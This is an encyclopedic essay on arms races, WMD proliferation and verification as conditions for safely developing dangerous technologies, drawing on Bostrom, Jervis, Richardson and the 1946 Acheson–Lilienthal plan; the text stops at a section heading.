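# Preventing arms races and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a condition for safe advanced technology

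## The claim and where it comes from

Some technologies let a small group or a single government kill very large numbers of people. Nuclear weapons already do, and researchers expect or fear that engineered diseases, self-replicating molecular machines and advanced artificial intelligence will too. Since 1945, governments and scholars have argued over what must be in place before anyone can develop such technologies at a tolerable risk. One recurring answer is that rivals must not be racing to build the weapons, the weapons must not be spreading to new owners, and protection must exist before many people have the capability.

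In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended that states shift gradually from seeking security through their own strength to building an international system "that can prevent arms races and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction". He left open which policies would achieve that.

### Terms

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon, or any other weapon that is comparably destructive. The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 is a clear example.

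An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up its weapons mainly because the other does. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to new holders. Pakistan's nuclear tests of 1998 are an example. Analysts sometimes also use the word when existing holders build more weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. They call this vertical proliferation, and the spread to new holders horizontal proliferation. Without an adjective, the word normally means the spread to new holders.

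A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and weapons purposes. For example, centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it enough for a bomb.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. A ban on nuclear testing is easier to verify than most, because a test can release radioactivity that other countries can measure. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, generalized from such cases in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), arguing that verification gets harder as forbidden work gets harder to tell apart from legitimate work. This makes dual use, where the same technology has both legitimate and forbidden uses, the main obstacle to verification.

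### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs as follows.

1. Some capabilities let a few people, or one state, kill very many.
2. Protection against such a capability takes time to build.
3. Racing shortens that time, since each rival deploys as soon as it can and puts off whatever slows it down.
4. Each new holder adds another chance that someone will use the weapon, and another party that any later agreement has to restrain.
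5. So governments must hold back both racing and spread until protection exists.

Simple arithmetic illustrates the point about new holders. Suppose that each of *n* holders has the same independent chance *p* of using the weapon in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, the yearly risk is about 9 percent with nine holders and about 63 percent with a hundred. These numbers are only an illustration, and independence is the model's weakest assumption, because nuclear states deter one another and a second holder may make the first more careful. The model fits small groups and individuals better, because some of them do not care about retaliation.

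"Protection" should also be read broadly. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg distinguish between preventing a catastrophe, responding before it reaches a global scale, and being resilient enough to survive it if it does. Vaccines and stockpiled food therefore both count as protection, although neither stops an attack.

Arms races and the spread of weapons are also separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. A world where very few hold a weapon can still be dangerous if those few are racing. Bostrom made this point about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule. He wrote that even if defences against a terrorist's device arrived in time, states with the technology could still drive each other into an arms race.

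### From giving up technologies to reordering them

The idea of putting defence first is much older than nuclear weapons. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

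Joy had no such faith in defences. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more than the older weapons, because their products might copy themselves and because a person could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or a large plant. He considered building shields against each danger but rejected the idea, because he thought a shield could not be ready in time and developing one would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He thought the molecular "immune system" that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed might attack the biosphere.

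Joy's remaining option was relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so weapons developed by an American programme would eventually have reached hostile states and terrorists.

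Joy thus accepted most of the argument but denied that protection would arrive, so in his view the restraint has to last indefinitely. An early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Joy had seen part of the difficulty himself. Because the new technologies were commercial, enforcement would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and these would intrude on privacy and threaten company secrets.

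Bostrom also doubted that bans would work. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and that a ban is especially easy to evade where the work needs no rare materials or big factories. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others, and called this policy differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted a sequence in which "defense systems are deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers", because once many parties share a secret or a technology, it becomes extremely hard to stop it from spreading further. For biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective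 gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological warfare agents for as long as possible.

In the same passage, Bostrom considered a development neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, but welcomed it if it came from countries "we identify as responsible", because it would widen their lead over potential enemies. Every government considers itself responsible, so if they all followed this rule, they would produce the race that Bostrom wanted to prevent.

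In 2019 Bostrom made the worry more general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration is an imagined 1933 in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Secrecy fails because other physicists will have the same idea, and confiscation fails because the materials are everywhere. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and Bostrom thinks this was luck.

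Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or as world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

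Two of his scenarios correspond to the two halves of the claim. "Easy nukes" is a problem of spread: so many people can destroy a city that some of them will. "Safe first strike" is a problem between a few powerful states, in which technology gives an advantage to whoever attacks first and mutual fear adds to the pressure to attack. He also describes cumulative damage, such as that caused by greenhouse gases, and pure accidents, but neither has much to do with racing or proliferation as such. A period of vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous method and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable. For some technologies it may never close, and he allows that nuclear weapons may be among them. If so, waiting for protection means restraint without end, which brings the argument back to Joy's.

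Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made Bostrom's principle more usable for research funders and regulators. They modelled their approach on climate policy, in which governments have advanced low-emission technologies ahead of the market to limit a known harm. They also propose promoting substitutes, an option that the picture of shields and weapons leaves out. A substitute does the useful job of a risky technology at lower risk, and so weakens the reason to build the risky one. They present the approach as one lens among several, and their wording became more cautious. The first version of the paper described it as a "responsible innovation principle", while the later subtitle uses "an innovation governance consideration".

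### Two readings of "precondition"

The word "precondition" can be read strictly or comparatively. In the strict sense, safety is impossible unless arms races and the spread of weapons stop until defences are in place. In the comparative sense, safety is more likely if defences arrive before the threat, and every year in which they gain on it has some value, even if the threat still arrives first.

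Bostrom has written in both senses. In his 2002 paper, he used the strict sense in a scenario where a laboratory has just built a device that can assemble almost anything, and destructive self-copying machines are much easier to make than a defence against them. He wrote that the only option then is to stop the technology from spreading until reliable countermeasures are in place, by force if persuasion fails. In the 2019 paper, he used the comparative sense, writing that protective technologies should ideally come first, but if they cannot, the sooner they follow the better, since other countermeasures "or luck" may keep the world safe until then.

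The superpowers ran an arms race, no adequate defence exists, and nine states now have nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. This does not refute the strict reading, because surviving a risk does not show that the risk was small. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on records of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites prominent security scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low. We cannot tell which view is right from a single course of history.

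Which reading fits a given technology probably depends on how many failures the world can absorb. Bostrom contrasts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where imperfect regulation may be enough, with machines that copy themselves in the wild, where a single breach could be fatal. The strict reading is plausible only for technologies close to the second extreme. For most real weapons, the comparative reading is more defensible. It is also less demanding and does not automatically justify the use of force.

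### Whether anyone can tell which technologies will protect

Even the comparative reading depends on people being able to tell protective technologies from harmful ones in advance. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is a reason to doubt that they can. A technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody knows then what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it and it is hard to change.

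Bostrom's own papers contain good evidence for the objection. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice instead made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. No funder sorting projects into harmful and protective would have classed mouse contraception as harmful. Bostrom also listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human intellect) among the ways that humanity might go extinct. In the same paper, he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against other dangers. He had an argument for both positions, but a rule that classes one technology as both harmful and protective gives a funder little guidance.

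Bostrom argues that rough foresight is enough for some choices. He concedes that differential development makes no sense if each invention's effects are a complete surprise, but he thinks there can be clues beforehand. His clearest example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could need less energy or a smaller plant. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also weaken one of the main barriers to making a bomb, and he finds it hard to see how the saving could compensate for that. Technologies for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes, by contrast, are clearly protective. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its relative timing are both "sometimes viable".

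That reply seems right but limited. It works at the two ends of the range, where one use of a technology dominates, but does little for the many general-purpose tools in between. It also addresses only half of the dilemma, because knowing that a project is dangerous does not give anyone the power to slow it down in another country.

### The dangers of the remedy

The other objection concerns what it would take to hold back the spread of a weapon that anybody could make. Bostrom considers milder measures and finds them too weak for the worst cases. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. That threshold could lie anywhere within a range of several factors of ten. Halving the number of willing people lowers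 it by only about a third of one factor of ten, so in most cases it would not bring the number below the threshold.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. For dangers that come from states, he discusses global governance strong enough to impose a solution.

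Bostrom acknowledges that both powers are dangerous. Surveillance on this scale could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority reach into every part of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. He claims to have given one reason for such powers, whose weight depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is, and does not judge whether they would be good overall. He also argues that waiting is risky, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning before a catastrophe might be hours or days. A society could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, with several independent bodies having to consent before anyone could use it. Building it carefully in calm times might even prevent a worse system from being built in a panic. He would start with narrower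 steps, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

The narrower steps are the strongest part of this answer, since they can be judged one at a time and reversed. The case for the full system is much weaker, because it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate and Bostrom largely doesn't weigh the drawbacks. He also grants that stronger domestic control might make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A rival government that took this seriously would have a strong reason to race for that position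 itself.

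## How rivals come to race

A government may race because it wants to dominate its neighbours, but states can also end up in an arms race when all of them would be content to keep what they have. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains how this happens and when it is most likely.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. People can usually protect their homes without endangering anyone else, for example by putting bars on the windows. But Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior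 German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany built its fleet against them, but that they often forgot how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

Governments make the dilemma worse when they do not understand it. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rivals know this too, so it takes their objections as proof of hostility. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

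A state can also mistake a greedy rival for a frightened one. Many in Britain in the 1930s believed that mutual fear had caused the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the existing order who could be satisfied. Reassurance works only on a frightened rival, but the arms programmes of frightened and greedy rivals can look much the same from outside.

### When attack is easier than defence

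Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how cheap and effective attack is compared with defence, and on whether forces built for attack look different from forces built for defence. Together, these two factors give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Worst case: arms races are likely and crises tempt states to strike first | A milder dilemma: states can often all be secure at once |
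| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; a build-up gives warning | Safest case |

The balance between attack and defence affects arms races mainly through cost. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack. If one side spends another dollar on arms, the other responds with 50 cents, the first responds with 25 cents, and the race dies out. If it takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, each response is larger than the last.

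The balance also determines whether striking first is an advantage. In 1914 European leaders thought it was, because Bismarck's wars had been quick and the winner had lost little. Each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. They were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. The same governments that rushed their armies forward kept their navies on the defensive, because they knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender at sea. That contrast is good evidence for Jervis's view, although it also shows that leaders act on their beliefs about the balance, which can be badly wrong.

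A land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so a rival cannot tell from the weapon what its owner intends. When Jervis wrote, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were of little use against other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond. Under nuclear deterrence, even a shield over cities counts as offensive, because its owner could attack with less fear of retaliation, so missile defence can itself fuel an arms race.

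The offence–defence balance still has uses as a variable, although some scholars reject it altogether. They argue that the concept is vague, that the same weapons serve both attack and defence, and that an ambitious state will use whatever it has. These are fair complaints about measurement, but writers on new technologies still need the concept. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) conclude in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that whether military competition in AI raises the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the technology favours offence or defence.

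### Non-offensive defence

If defensive forces look threatening, a state could try to buy forces that can defend its territory but cannot invade anyone else's. European peace researchers developed this proposal, called non-offensive defence, during the Cold War. Horst Afheldt, who has the best claim to inventing it, wanted very small units spread evenly across the country. They would be too weak to threaten a neighbour and too scattered to be a good target for a surprise attack.

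The aim is for both rivals to be secure, which requires each side's defence to be stronger than the other side's attack. Equal forces do not guarantee this. Suppose each side has 100 units of attacking strength and 80 of defending strength, so that each can overrun the other. If both cut their attacking strength to 60, they are still equal, but now both are safe.

Advocates concede that no weapon is purely defensive, since an invading army needs anti-aircraft guns too. They therefore judge a force as a whole, by whether it has the transport, supplies and armour to fight far from home. They also argue that giving up the ability to invade need not weaken a country, because a defender on prepared ground can, as a rule of thumb, hold off an attacker three times as strong. However, that rule applies to single battles, not whole wars.

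Allies pose a harder problem for non-offensive defence. After 1918 France promised to protect states in Eastern Europe, and Jervis points out that it could keep that promise only by attacking Germany. A France unable to invade would have reassured Germany but left Poland without French protection. Non-offensive defence therefore suits a country that has only its own territory to protect. It is also hard to apply to weapons of mass destruction, which cannot hold ground. The closest nuclear equivalent is probably a missile submarine that can retaliate but cannot disarm its rival.

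### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and a Quaker, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. He wrote the arms levels of two countries as *x* and *y* and described how each changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
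- *a* and *b* measure what Richardson called fatigue, the drag that a country's own arms burden puts on further increases.
- *g* and *h* stand for grievances, the part of the build-up that does not depend on how much either side has. A negative value means goodwill.

The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. With positive grievances, the two countries settle at a stable level only if *ab* > *kl*, meaning fatigue outweighs reaction. The first country's level is then (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*). If the two countries are identical, this simplifies to *g*/(*a* − *k*).

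Take *a* = 1 and *g* = 10. The result is very sensitive to how strongly the countries react to each other.

| Reaction strength *k* | Level at which arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 |
| 1 or more | None: arms grow without limit |

A small increase in mutual fear can thus double the size of both arsenals, and a slightly larger one lets them grow without limit. Unlimited growth would also be hard to recognise early. If both countries start with no arms, each has about 9 units after one unit of time when *k* is 0.8, and about 10.5 when *k* is 1.1. After ten units of time, each has about 43 in the first case and 172 in the second.

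If *k* is again 1.1 but goodwill of the same size replaces the grievance of 10, so that *g* = −10, the outcome depends on how many arms the countries start with. They disarm if both have fewer than 100 units, but race without limit if both have more than 100, despite the goodwill. Under these assumptions, an agreement reached early can succeed where the same agreement would fail later.

The equations also connect racing with the spread of weapons. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries may have no stable level even when each pair of them does. If *k* is 0.6, and *a* and *g* are still 1 and 10, two countries settle at 25 units each. If a third identical country joins them, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which is more than *a*, so they never stop arming.

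Richardson modestly described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He found support for them in the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. But as Smith explains, the same growth could come from arms industries and military bureaucracies inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third. Most surveys of later research find little evidence that stable equations of this type link the military spending of real rivals. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear. The equations can therefore show what would follow if rivals react to each other in this way, but are of little use for forecasting.

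### Two games

In Richardson's model, countries react automatically. Game theory instead models what each country would choose if its leaders stopped to think, which depends on how they rank the outcomes. Each number in the table below is the value of an outcome to one side, and higher is better.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
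| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 3. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they stay at their posts to trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In that game, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, so it races only when it doubts that the other will hold back.

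Verification has different effects in the two games. Let *p* be one side's estimate of the chance that its rival is holding back. In the stag hunt, holding back is the better choice once *p* is above one half. If inspections raise *p* from 40 to 90 percent, the expected value of holding back rises from 2.2 to 3.7, while that of racing rises from 2.4 to 2.9, so the best choice switches from racing to holding back without any penalties or enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth exactly one point more than holding back at every value of *p*, so a side with proof that its rival has stopped still does better by racing and taking advantage of that restraint.

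Inspection can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if the rivals expect to face the same choice repeatedly and each will respond to cheating by racing. A cheat who goes unnoticed for one round gains one extra point, then loses a point in every later round. One who goes unnoticed for ten rounds gains ten points before losing any. Inspection helps here by detecting cheating quickly, and it works only because punishment follows. Jervis also recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side can lose much at any step.

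Jervis attaches particular importance to the bottom row of the table, which shows how a state fares when it holds back while its rival races. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Suppose that better protection raises the value of that outcome in the stag hunt from 1 to 1.8. Holding back then becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 17 percent, rather than 50 percent. This is a reason to build defences early even if no one ever attacks, because a protected state needs less trust to stop racing. But Jervis adds that if the protection comes from being stronger than everyone else, it frightens the others and they arm.

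Leaders do not always consider that both sides could hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not what would happen if neither did.

It is also not always clear which game a rivalry resembles, because that depends on what leaders think victory is worth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligent AI would be a stag hunt, because even the winner would risk a war, loss of control over the system and the end of democracy at home. An article in *War on the Rocks* gives reason for doubt, noting that some arms agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. If mutual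 racing is the worst outcome for both sides, the game is Chicken, and each side has a dangerous incentive to convince the other that it will not stop.

### Trading safety for speed

In both games, racing is a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead modelled how much safety each competitor gives up to finish first. They had in mind teams building the first powerful AI, but they write that the model can also apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

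Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

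Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake, the follower must cut its safety level to just under *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's level, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake.

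With enmity at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A lead of 0.9 reduces that chance to 10 percent, and a lead of 1 or more removes it. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster at a lead of 0.1 to 80 percent, and a lead of 0.5 is then enough for complete safety.

The model's most surprising result concerns information. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

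| What the teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, sees an even chance of winning. Cutting safety a little would raise that chance only slightly, and would add risk in every case where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to cut corners if it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader in a close race knows that it is close and has to take risks to stay ahead. In this example, the lead is smaller than 1 three times out of four. It is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, although when capability matters little and enmity is low, knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own.

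More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 60 percent. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more competitors.

This result concerns knowledge of a rival's strength. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the result is not an argument against verifying that a rival is keeping its promises. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust-building. The model also takes capabilities as given and leaves out how trying to get ahead would affect the rival's own programme, so it does not show that a government should race to gain a comfortable lead.

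### Why inspection is so hard to agree

It is hard to learn whether a rival is complying with an arms agreement without also learning how strong it is. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save most of that expense by negotiating the result that a race would produce, yet they rarely do. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it.

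In their account, states don't do so because a visit to check that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also reveal what an attacker needs to know about the base. A workable agreement must therefore let inspectors learn enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. If the same visit reveals both kinds of information, there may be no level of inspection that both sides would accept.

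They formalise the argument with two states, one of which may arm in secret. Without inspections, the other has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Writing *G* for the future gain from becoming armed compared with being caught, an agreement can survive on that basis only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs *k* and has a chance λ of producing the weapon within one period. δ is the weight states put on the next period. The left-hand side is what a state stands to lose by cheating. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding a race or war, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

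For example, if δ is 0.99, λ is 0.1, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10, the agreement holds when spying detects about one attempt in three. If *S* is 5, spying has to detect nearly four in five. Inspections raise the detection rate, but what the inspecting state learns also improves its prospects in a war, so it may come to prefer attacking over keeping the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three histories:

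- **Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.** In their reading, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this contributed to the war of 2003.
- **The great powers between the world wars.** France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because they would reveal its own military weaknesses. The most successful limits covered only large warships, which states could count reliably through espionage.
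- **The Cold War.** The superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought these would give little else away.

The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries, but three cases are a small sample, and other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block agreements only because governments refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy the hawks. That is plausible, but hard to distinguish from the simpler possibility that some hawks would oppose any agreement.

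Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects combining monitoring with security to be harder in South Asia or the Middle East than it was for the superpowers, because the forces there are relatively small. If a state has only a few dozen weapons, inspections that reveal their locations could give a rival the information it needs to destroy them. New holders are therefore likely to be the hardest to bring into an agreement that depends on inspection, which is another reason to worry about proliferation.

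Dual use, which Joy saw as an obstacle to verification, also gives states more to lose from agreements. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman write that verification has worked best where the weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian products and separate from the wider economy.

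Rivals can still reach agreement. According to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Vaynman, political upheaval such as a change of leadership can make arms control between adversaries possible because their future behaviour becomes uncertain.

### Whether arms races lead to war

After the First World War, Grey wrote that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war". Richardson suspected the same, and his figures for 1908 to 1914 seemed to fit. But he also noted that arms races had not preceded other conflicts, and a race can end in bankruptcy or exhaustion instead of war. The Cold War arms race, the largest in history, ended without a direct war between the superpowers.

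Researchers have since compared larger numbers of disputes to see whether those that follow arms races end in war more often. The main difficulty is that long-standing rivals are more likely both to build up their weapons and to fight, so arms races and wars would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

A raw comparison of disputes with and without arms races can mislead, because long-standing rivals may be more likely both to race and to go to war. Suppose that 40 of 100 disputes between such rivals end in war, compared with 10 of 100 disputes between other countries. Suppose also that an arms race comes before 60 of the rivals' disputes and 10 of the others, but has no effect on whether war follows. War would then follow 25 of the 70 disputes with an arms race (36 percent) and 25 of the 130 without one (19 percent), so arms races would wrongly appear to nearly double the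 risk of war.

The natural remedy is to compare rivals who race with rivals who do not. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison did so in 2005, examining conventional arms races during periods of rivalry, and Katzke and Futerman cite their work as support for the view that arms races can cause conflict. This comparison does not settle whether arms races cause conflict, because rivalries differ in intensity. A government that expects a war soon will arm for it, and in that case the prospect of war causes the build-up.

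There are also good reasons to think that some arms races cause wars. A state that is falling behind may attack while it still can, especially if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage. Under Jervis's worst conditions, where striking first gives an advantage, a build-up can turn a crisis into a war that neither side planned. Because of these mechanisms, the danger probably varies a lot from one arms race to another, so an average across all of them would be a poor guide to any particular case. It would be even less reliable for weapons of mass destruction, because so few states have raced to build them.

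## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its government proposed that an international body take over the technology, eventually including the American part, before a second country could build a bomb. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, calls this the first time diplomats tried to set up worldwide control of a scientific discovery. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb three years later.

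The 1946 plan built on a November 1945 declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. Countries therefore could not rely on building defences first or on secrecy. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led American wartime science, had already forecast that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years.

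### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, to study controls on atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented the results that March and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

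The consultants first tried to design inspections that could enforce a ban on bombs, and concluded that inspections alone would fail. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector who finds a plant still has to work out what its owner intends. They cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters and accounts. Able scientists would not want such work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. As long as countries ran their own plants, suspicion of the others would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

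The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. This looked feasible because a chain reaction needs uranium, and rich deposits exist in relatively few places. Countries could still do other research, make medical isotopes and run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would treat to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants expected the authority's own plants to produce about half of all atomic power.

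The plan's main advantage was that it made violations easier to detect. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what the mine was for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They also thought it would be impossible to hide a secret programme that ran from mine to bomb and was large enough to matter.

The authority could not have defended its plants against the host country. The consultants therefore wanted plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs and could arm too. Wu reports that Acheson and Conant saw the whole plan mainly as a warning device.

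The plan would have given clearer but shorter warning that a country was building a bomb. Acheson's committee thought that if a country could build bombs in five years unaided, the first American disclosures might save it up to a year. The American negotiator later estimated that once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A year still leaves time to respond, but every country with a plant would be closer to a bomb than before. Safeguards on civilian nuclear power have to deal with the same problem.

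### What Baruch changed

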